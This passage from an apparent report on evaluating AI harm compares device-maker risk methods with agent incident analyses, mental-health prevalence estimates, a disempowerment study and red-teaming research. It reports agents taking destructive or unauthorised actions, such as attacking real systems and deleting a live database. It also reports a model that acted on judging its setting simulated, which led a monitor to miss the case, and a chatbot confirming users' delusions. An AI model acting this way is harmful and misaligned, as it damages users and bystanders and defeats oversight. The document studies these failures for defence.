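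This view rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

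The false statement about the internet was therefore only part of the problem. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack, so they were underspecified in Ji and colleagues' sense. One sentence naming the permitted target might have stopped Opus 4.7, though probably not Mythos 5.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. That seems right for break-ins, but ordinary users often give an agent a false premise in good faith. A user can easily say "this is only the test copy" and be wrong. Grigorev believed that his agent was deleting duplicates, and the developer who lost 48,218 files thought the agent was working on copies. Everyday tasks are also worth using to test what an agent does when the evidence contradicts its user.

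In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two later models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The later models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the test cannot show what they would do on a real network.

### Controls for agents

The device makers rank written rules as the weakest control, and these incidents support that ranking. PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, Replit's customer had declared a freeze, and the developer with the test folders had put the originals off limits. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that something outside the model has to enforce them.

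**Narrow permissions** come closest to making the harmful action impossible. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent could not have deleted the volume. Separate cloud accounts would have protected Grigorev's course platform. Anthropic says that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what the agent will need, and people who find this tedious tend to grant everything.

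**Undo** works even when nobody foresaw the error. Before the PocketOS loss, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program that sent the same command deleted the volume immediately. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48 hours to programs. Undo protects against misread instructions, false premises and simple mistakes, as long as the agent cannot delete the backup along with the original. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and a program restores one every night to check that it works. However, undo cannot make a leaked secret private again or reverse the disruption to PocketOS's customers that Saturday.

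**Previews** show the user what an agent is about to do, and they rely on the user reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of the requests they see. Most of those requests are probably fine, so the high rate need not mean users are careless, but it is hard to stay alert through a long run of harmless requests. A preview is more likely to work if it appears only for serious actions and describes the result. "Delete the live course database, last used one minute ago" would be much harder to approve without thinking than a command that sounds harmless. None of these researchers measured how many losses a preview prevents.

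**Clarifying questions** have the best data behind them, and the results are disappointing. Ji and colleagues suggest choosing a harness with a built-in way to ask the user, because one model asked three times as often when it ran in its maker's own harness. Their results for all runs, however, do not show that the extra questions prevented damage:

| Model and harness | Ended with a question | Wrong target or went too far | Did only what was right |
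|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku in OpenCode | 38.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku in Claude Code | 44.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 46.3% | 36.8% |

When Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions, it did the right thing less often and overstepped just as much. The extra questions seem to have come in cases where it would otherwise have acted correctly or done nothing. Asking may help more than the table suggests, because nobody answered the questions, and answers could have made many of those runs correct. The two harnesses also differ in other ways. Still, an agent that asks more questions is not necessarily asking them at the right moments.

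Agents asked for clarification more often when the object was unclear, but not when a mistake would do more damage. Ordinary software in the harness could add the missing check. If a request to delete "the old one" matches three objects, the harness could refuse to continue until the user picks one from a list. Wrong targets fell from 75.1% to 9.6% when the instruction named the object, which gives a rough idea of how much such a list might help if people choose correctly from it.

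**Monitors** are separate programs that watch what an agent does and can block its actions. Anthropic ran several on its records of the three main incidents, with mixed results. New monitors that run in real time reliably caught the behaviour, and the one in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning about a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

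### Testing for destructive actions before release

Developers test agents for this kind of behaviour, but the tests have missed important cases. According to Crane, when Railway's chief executive heard of the deletion, he replied that it should not have been possible and that the company had tests for it. Railway continuously tests its own assistant, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. But the command that deleted PocketOS's database came from another company's agent, through an older route that skipped those protections.

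Railway's engineers could have found the gap with a fault tree. Starting from "a customer's live data is gone", they would have listed every way to delete a volume and seen that one route had a 48-hour delay and another had none. They would not have needed to know anything about AI, since a mistyped line in a customer's own program could have done the same damage.

Anthropic's pre-release tests also failed to reveal how far its models would go. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, along with other tests for the same behaviour, but expects that gaps remain.

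Tests with ordinary users would help fill in the rest. A developer could ask participants to bring one of their own folders and have the agent do a routine job, such as renumbering pages, on a disposable copy. Participants would write the instructions themselves, since a tester who knows what could go wrong will tend to write carefully. Some copies should include traps found in real folders, such as a shortcut to another location or a file labelled "old" that is still in use.

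The testers should not rely on participants to notice damage. Someone who sees the pages correctly renumbered will probably report a success and discover the missing notes a month later. Ji's method of comparing everything before and after the task would catch the loss immediately. The testers could then ask each participant which changes they had wanted, to determine whether the agent had gone too far.

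Fifteen participants would very likely expose an agent that oversteps in one job out of five, but finding a loss that happens once in 10,000 jobs calls for automated search. The 117 rewordings from AutoElicit are public, so a developer could run them after every update. But they could also end up in a model's training data, and a good result would then be weaker evidence of safety. New searches avoid that problem, and starting them from instructions that participants had typed, with the mistakes left in, would keep the wording closer to what people really ask for.

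## Looking for harm in real conversations and incident reports

Testers can try a few hundred situations before an assistant's release, but users will try millions in its first week. Device makers have the same problem on a smaller scale, so they keep revising their risk analysis after launch. If they learn of an unlisted error from complaints or injury reports, they add it to the analysis and reconsider the design.

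A chatbot's developer has a full record of the conversation but usually doesn't know what the user did afterwards. The maker of an infusion pump, by contrast, may learn that a patient was hurt but often has to reconstruct what the nurse did. Few people file a formal report about bad advice from a chatbot, so developers mostly look for harm in their logs.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

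In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or of depending emotionally on the chatbot. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote guides that define each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and looked for matching messages in live traffic.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide | Emotional reliance |
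|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Possible signs of an emergency | Explicit signs of possible planning or intent | Signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT |
| Users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People, at 800 million weekly users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated the 560,000 figure, and the same method gives the other two user counts. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the columns overlap. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

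ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the percentages had stayed the same, at least 700,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues found 32.1 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies in 2026, which is close to the 0.03% in the table but measures something different. They counted replies in which the model behaved badly, while the 2025 figure is the share of messages that suggest a user is too attached.

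These percentages show roughly how many people there are for whom a bad reply would be dangerous. They don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, and some may have got help sooner because of one. Measuring harm would also require knowing how often they received a bad reply and what they did after reading it.

OpenAI answers the first question only in relative terms. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of live replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI doesn't say which. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to draw bad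 replies, so the remaining 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated judge can apply a rule consistently, but it cannot resolve experts' disagreement about which replies are bad.

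OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Device makers use complaints in much the same way. This change may well protect more people than the counts do.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

OpenAI points out that a system sensitive enough to catch most dangerous conversations will also flag some harmless ones. When harm is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

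Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |

Only one flag in 12 is correct. A developer that reported every flag as a harmful conversation would overstate the problem about elevenfold. It would also struggle to see progress, because if a better model halved the number of harmful conversations, the number of flags would fall only 4%, from about 1,090 to 1,045.

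The harm rate in this example, 0.01%, is the same as OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce that figure even if no user had such signs. Some ChatGPT users certainly do have psychosis, but OpenAI did not publish its sample size or the classifier's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 0.01% is false alarms.

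In principle, a developer can subtract the false alarms, but it must know their rate very precisely. If the detector flags 0.11% of harmless conversations and the developer assumes 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 211 harmful conversations instead of 100. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of its value would require checking nearly 400,000 harmless conversations.

Reading a sample of the flagged conversations is much easier. A reviewer who reads 200 of the 1,090 at random will find about 17 real cases, which is enough to estimate that the flagged conversations include between 50 and 130 real cases. The sample excludes the 10 harmful conversations that the detector missed. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one of them.

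If the aim is to help people in danger, someone has to read every flag rather than a sample. At five minutes each, the flags from a million conversations would take one person about 90 hours. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need more than 1,100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

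A second detector could recheck the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 real cases and about one false alarm. But two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. For example, a realistic short story about a stalker could mislead both.

### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

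The largest published study of this kind is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's researchers sampled 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations over one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. Excluding malicious users makes the results unusually relevant to ordinary use.

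The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. They separately looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user expressing regret. The table combines their results with the rounded rates in Anthropic's summary.

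| What may be distorted | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | User systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | User hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

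The last column also draws on conversations with moderate potential, which is why its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe one.

In some of the severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, users asked Claude to write all their messages to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending each one.

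Only the first row clearly describes a fault in the assistant. The other two depend largely on what users ask for, and someone who wants advice on everything may be happy to get it. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who have great potential to disempower their patients but mostly do not.

The averages also combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the overall rate would fall without anyone being safer.

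The study's closest evidence of actual harm comes from conversations with signs that disempowerment had happened, roughly 270 for actions and 720 for beliefs. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others adopted a conspiracy theory and ended relationships or confronted people because of it, and most of them still believed it.

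These counts are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the same conversation to say so. But the researchers checked this part of the classifier only lightly, adjusting its instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of examples.

Sharma and colleagues tested the model's main ratings against one person's judgement of 50 conversations. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though within one level is a generous standard on a four-level scale. Some false alarms are easy to spot. For example, a classifier meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

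As with flattery, users' ratings were a poor guide to harm. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had risen. They could not say why, but one possible reason is that models had improved in other ways. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 500 drew complaints about simple mistakes and 20 were disempowering. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.9% even though the number is still 20.

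Despite these weaknesses, a developer can use the study in a risk analysis. For the regretted messages, the user task is to send a message that the assistant drafted, the possible error is to send it unchanged while upset, and the harm is a damaged relationship. As a control, the assistant could ask what the user wants to say before drafting the message. The developer could test this by asking users a day or two later whether they were glad they sent it.

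### Harm that builds up over weeks

Both companies' figures describe single messages, conversations or weeks, but some harm takes longer to develop. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in JMIR Mental Health, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They argue that most safety tests miss this because they score one reply, usually the last.

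If a user suspects that a neighbour is watching them, a single reply calling the worry understandable may be harmless. Fifty such replies over three weeks, to a person who is sleeping less and has stopped seeing friends, could help turn the suspicion into a firm belief. A test that scored each reply separately might pass all fifty. Morrin and colleagues point out that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can be harmful even when the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe.

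Long conversations also give the assistant more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of endorsing a delusion, the assistant would do so at least once in 5% of five-reply conversations and 87% of 200-reply conversations. The real risk probably rises faster, because each reply depends on earlier ones, and an assistant that has endorsed a belief once may build on it.

Morrin and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations, and that Microsoft temporarily limited the length of Bing chatbot conversations in 2023 for a similar reason. They also describe an OpenAI test in which users asked for suicide or self-harm instructions in conversations of up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more reliable. OpenAI estimates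 that its models at that time were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

A 40-turn test is long by current standards, but still shorter than the conversations in the worst cases. Many recent tests stop at five turns, and two of the more ambitious ones that Morrin and colleagues discuss stop at 10 and 12. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

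Newer models do better, at least in shorter simulations. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluation organisation, published a test of 77 model variants on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The conversations were also only about 20 messages long, counting both sides, so the test could not show what happens over three weeks.

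Even a longer transcript would not be enough to show a user's state of mind, because two people can write almost the same words when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. Morrin and colleagues, who note that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, and how they slept that night.

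They also question the usual way a chatbot stops a dangerous conversation, which is by refusing to continue. Research on psychotherapy and crisis lines suggests that ending contact suddenly can do harm. Nobody has shown that this applies to chatbots, but a developer should test the effect on people before assuming that refusing is safe.

### What 499 reported incidents show

Researchers outside the companies have no access to the logs, so they often rely on public reports. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 incidents from two public databases. Two of the researchers reviewed the incidents by hand and recorded who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong.

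Of the 499 incidents, 301 were tied to the way people used the system, and only 118 to its development and evaluation. The details contradict the impression these counts give that ordinary users cause most of the trouble.

| Use-related failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Fraud with a faked voice or video |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | A student who cheats with a chatbot |
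| Improper use | 23 | A lawyer who files invented information without checking it |
| Contested use | 7 | A dispute over whether someone used AI at all |

Two-thirds of the use-related incidents involved deliberate misuse, often with deepfakes. Device makers would call most of that abnormal use. The category closest to overreliance, improper use, accounts for less than 5% of all 499 incidents. The report's other categories also contain evidence on ordinary users, including 56 incidents in which a system stated something false as fact and six in which a developer failed to anticipate a plausible use. Some incidents belong to several categories, so these counts can't be added to get a total for ordinary use.

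Most of the victims had not used the system. They included people whose faces appeared in faked pornography and companies that lost money to impostors. Ordinary use can also harm bystanders. When PocketOS's agent deleted the bookings database, the car rental firms and their customers suffered, and when a chatbot tells someone that their spouse is a narcissist, the spouse has no chance to reply. Usability tests observe only the user, so developers have to add bystanders to the risk analysis deliberately.

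The incident counts do not measure how often harms occur. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues recorded only one case in which the harm was overreliance, yet in experiments people often accept more than half of an assistant's planted errors. People often do not notice overreliance and rarely report it. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes most harm that builds up over weeks. The counts may also overstate some harm, because the coders assumed the worst when a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt.

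Press attention can make the rarer kind of incident look more common. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but suppose, for illustration, that databases record one in 10 malicious incidents, because deepfakes make good stories, and only one in 10,000 cases of improper use. The 198 malicious incidents on record would then represent about 2,000 real ones, and the 23 cases of improper use would represent about 230,000.

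### What users complain about

People who would never report an incident may still complain online. For *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to sort the risks people described into the seven categories of a US government framework. Its output matched the researchers' labels on 87% of the 200 entries they had labelled by hand.

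Users most often described problems with validity and reliability, meaning that the chatbot did not do its job correctly. In the incident databases, by contrast, malicious use dominates. People seem to complain about problems they run into themselves, while the databases mostly contain incidents reported in the news. The complaints are therefore probably a better starting point for a developer interested in ordinary users.

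The second most prominent concern varied by product. Discussions of GPT models featured more safety and fairness problems, those of Gemini more privacy problems, and those of Claude more security problems. These differences might reflect the products or, equally, who uses them and what those users like to discuss. The sample consists of top-ranking posts, many from forums devoted to AI, so it favours enthusiasts and popular complaints.

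As with the GPT-4o update, the complaints cover only what users noticed, so they work best for finding new kinds of failure and are nearly useless for showing that a failure is rare.

### Silent victims and companies that study themselves

The people who suffer most may never complain. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Her story does not show that the chatbot caused her death, but no incident database could have connected the two if nobody had looked at her chat history. There may be other such deaths where nobody checked the chats.

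The companies' logs include such conversations, which is their great advantage over public reports. But each company decides what to count, how to define it and whether to publish the results. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures that reflect badly on their products in some ways, outsiders cannot know which analyses the companies ran and did not publish. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier's instructions so that other companies could repeat the study, but checking the original results requires the conversations.

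Transluce's evaluation used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce also published the transcripts, its scores and a template of the legal agreements it signed. This is much better than a company grading itself, although Transluce still depended on what the companies agreed to share. An outside auditor could go further by running its own detector on a company's live logs and reading a random sample of the conversations it flags, without taking any data out of the company.

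Privacy is a good reason to be careful with such access. People tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else, and they might stop if they expected a stranger to read them. Anthropic's researchers checked their classifiers on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample, they saw only rates and a model's summaries of what groups of conversations had in common. This protects users but makes mistakes harder to catch, and the researchers found during development that the summaries did not always match the transcripts. Finding harm that builds over weeks would be more intrusive, because someone would have to link one person's conversations.

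Morrin and colleagues suggest asking for consent instead. Doctors would report suspected cases, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to hospital admissions and other health records under strict controls. The donors would not be typical, and someone who believes a chatbot has exposed a plot against them is unlikely to volunteer while they still believe it. But researchers would finally learn what happened to some of these people after the chat.

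## Adversarial red teaming compared with tests on ordinary users

When a harm shows up in a company's logs, someone has usually suffered it already, so AI developers often look for harms before release through red teaming. Red teamers try to break a chatbot, whereas participants in a usability test want its help. This difference affects which harms each group finds and what a developer can conclude if they find none.

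### How a red-teaming exercise works

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise choose the system, the kinds of harm to look for and the testers, who may be crowdworkers, doctors, security specialists or a language model. They also write instructions, which range from a single line to several hundred words and often list what testers must not do. The testers then type prompts, read the replies and adjust their approach, for between half an hour and two weeks. These ranges come from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 228 exercises and methods.

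A person or another model judges whether each reply was harmful. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful reply. Everyone behind those attempts was trying to get one, so a rate of 17% does not mean that 17% of users will get a harmful reply.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually open exercise. In autumn 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited any adult living in the United States to take part online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and TV guide. The exercise was a contest, and the organisers picked the team for a later exercise from the 30 highest scorers.

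### Where red teaming is strongest

Red teamers can find severe harms that are far too rare to appear in a small user test. Suppose that a chatbot gives a certain dangerous reply once in 100,000 ordinary conversations. If 15 participants have ten conversations each, the chance that any of them sees it is about 0.15%. A red teamer who aims for that reply and succeeds on 2% of attempts is very likely to find it with the same amount of typing:

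1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

Some harms would never come up in a test on ordinary users, no matter how many took part. For example, watching people plan dinner with a chatbot won't show whether it would help someone make a poison.

Red teaming also fits how attackers behave. An ordinary person asks once or twice and acts on the answer, but an attacker can keep trying. A method that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 tries, and the attacker can then tell others what worked. A developer worried about attackers therefore needs to know whether any attack can succeed, which is hard to judge from an average failure rate over ordinary conversations. Attackers also adapt when a developer blocks them, so red teams have to keep inventing new attacks. Device makers mostly exclude attackers as abnormal users, so device makers' methods offer little help against them.

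Red teams can also automate much of the work. Feffer and colleagues ran their attacking program on a model small enough for a single graphics processor, and it produced thousands of attempts. Automation also reduces how much people have to read, which matters because several red teamers have described lasting distress from violent or pornographic output.

Even without automation, a red team can find many failures quickly. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems at a two-day event in Virginia in October 2024. Few usability tests would find that many failures in two days. But a developer can't tell from the count how many of the 139 would ever affect someone who wasn't attacking the system, and the full results had not been published when The Decoder reported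 on them.

### How the instructions shape the findings

Red teamers look for what their instructions specify. Feffer and colleagues found that published accounts of red teaming often omit these instructions, and they set out to measure how much the wording matters.

One review of red teaming covered 38 exercises run by people and 190 automated methods. The set-ups differed in 13 ways, including how specifically the instructions named the harm, whether they defined harm or gave examples, and how much the testers were paid. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same harm but give their testers almost entirely different instructions.

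The researchers took five sets of instructions written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each version, and a standard program refined them. The researchers tried the prompts on five target models, for 22,500 attempts, and kept 20,812 after dropping faulty responses. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

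| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples of harmful behaviour | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| How precisely they named the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% most specific |

The results in the last row varied by type of harm. The success rate fell as the instructions became more specific for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but for psychological harm it was highest with the most specific instructions, at 22.7%.

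The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the program's success rate nearly as much as which model it attacked. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20%. All the factors in the researchers' statistical model, including the target, together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in results.

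Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision, not a discovery". If an exercise finds few harms of some kind, the system may be safe from them, or the instructions may have directed testers to other harms. No exercise can rule out a harm that nobody told the testers to look for. For example, the most specific instructions on physical harm were to ask for directions for making a particular poison. A tester who followed them would never think to describe a headache without saying how fast it began.

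As with red teaming, whoever writes the tasks for a user test limits what it can find. But participants in a user test, unlike red teamers, also make mistakes that nobody wrote into the task, such as entering a weight in pounds when the device expects kilograms.

The experiment's main limit is that language models took the place of human testers. Language models can react strongly to small changes in wording that a person would barely notice. People can ask the organisers what they meant, and they bring their own ideas about what is harmful. The researchers suggest that definitions lowered the success rate by triggering refusals. If it was the attacking model that became more cautious, the effect might not appear in human testers at all.

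The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. The researchers compared only five original sets of instructions, some with examples and some without, rather than adding or removing examples themselves, so some other feature of the instructions could explain the difference. The pattern still held when they repeated the experiment with a stronger commercial model as the attacker, and again with that model as the target. Feffer and colleagues want their simulations to prompt studies of human red teamers, not to replace those studies.

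### Red teamers who rarely meet users

Many red teamers apparently don't talk to users regularly, though doing so might help them write better instructions. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Few of them used research on users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers. One named teenagers whose mental state the system might affect, while another mentioned only customers of the company's shopping platform.

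Some red teamers worked from lists of sensitive terms. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand such terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. This method can catch a banned slogan, but it would miss harmful advice about migraine that is kindly worded and contains none of the terms.

One interviewee described a company that included users in its red teaming, but it picked especially aggressive ones and asked them to disrupt the system. His team also surveyed users and found that older people who had received false information even once from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. They might then ignore a real warning, and a tester who only tries to provoke false alerts could easily overlook that harm.

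Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software was finished, and four described red teaming that took place just before release. Fixes are expensive by then, and some managers did not want to hear about them. One red teamer said his boss had hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Device makers run formative tests early to avoid these problems.

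These 17 people do not represent the whole industry. The researchers found many of them through personal contacts, more than half had under a year of experience, and five were university researchers. Large American developers may work differently.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or evaluate the collections of prompts that red teams use. The study found that these specialists tended to overlook the setting in which someone uses a system, the kind of conversation, and who the user is. The researchers trace this to red teaming's origins in military exercises and computer security, where harm comes from a hostile actor. Because teams reuse one another's collections, a narrow idea of harm can spread from the people who wrote the prompts to many other teams.

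Kennedy and colleagues raise a related complaint that in-house red teams tend to favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might describe. In their public exercise, they brought in a wider range of people but still told all of them to attack. Someone trying to break a meal planner will type different things from what they would type when using it to feed a child with a nut allergy.

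### Can a red teamer play an innocent user?

Red teamers can imitate well-meaning users. Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested 100 generative AI products, imitates both attackers and ordinary people who run into a failure by accident. Its framework describes a failure by the steps that led to it, the weakness that made it possible and the damage it could do, whether or not anyone meant harm.

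This approach is sensible because a weakness needs fixing whether a malicious user or a well-meaning one finds it. AutoElicit, which searches for harmless requests that lead agents to do damage, shows that developers can automate a version of it.

But a tester who plays an innocent user still has to think of the mistake first. Playing the user is therefore closer to the analysis device makers do among themselves than to their tests with participants. It can catch errors that an expert foresees but will miss many others.

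Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tried giving this role to a program. They started with an existing automated method, which rewrites harmful prompts until a model gives an unsafe answer, and added personas, which are short descriptions of imagined people. Some personas were red-teaming experts, such as a political strategist, and others were regular users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote the personas in some runs, and a language model generated new ones during others.

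They tested each version on six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The variety score in the table is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Average success rate | Variety of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Expert: political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
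| User: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Users invented by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas clearly raised the success rate. User personas made little difference to it, but those the model invented gave the most varied prompts. The variety score compares only words, though, so prompts with a high score may still expose the same kinds of harm.

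The low rates for the mother and the yoga instructor don't show that ordinary users are fairly safe, because every prompt began as a request from HarmBench, a public collection of prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. The personas changed who was asking and how, but the requests still sought something harmful. In one successful attempt, the mother asked how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. Her prompts did not test whether an honest question, such as one about a child's fever, could get a dangerous answer.

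Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas fall far short of real people's experience and can be stereotypes. They built a version that lets people write their own personas, and watched 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI systems use it. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves, with details such as hobbies and jobs. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I" than when writing about an invented character. One said it "felt too close and I kept pulling back."

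People who imagine themselves as the user are mostly reluctant to ask for harmful things. Red teams can use an invented character to help overcome that reluctance. For someone studying ordinary use, it shows that a test made of harmful requests leaves out most of what these people would type. One participant said that some prompts generated from their own persona were "not necessarily things I would do or say".

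Developers could keep the personas and start from harmless requests instead. The program would then look for replies that could hurt the person asking. The simulated users would still have their usual flaws.

### NIST's trial of three methods on the same applications

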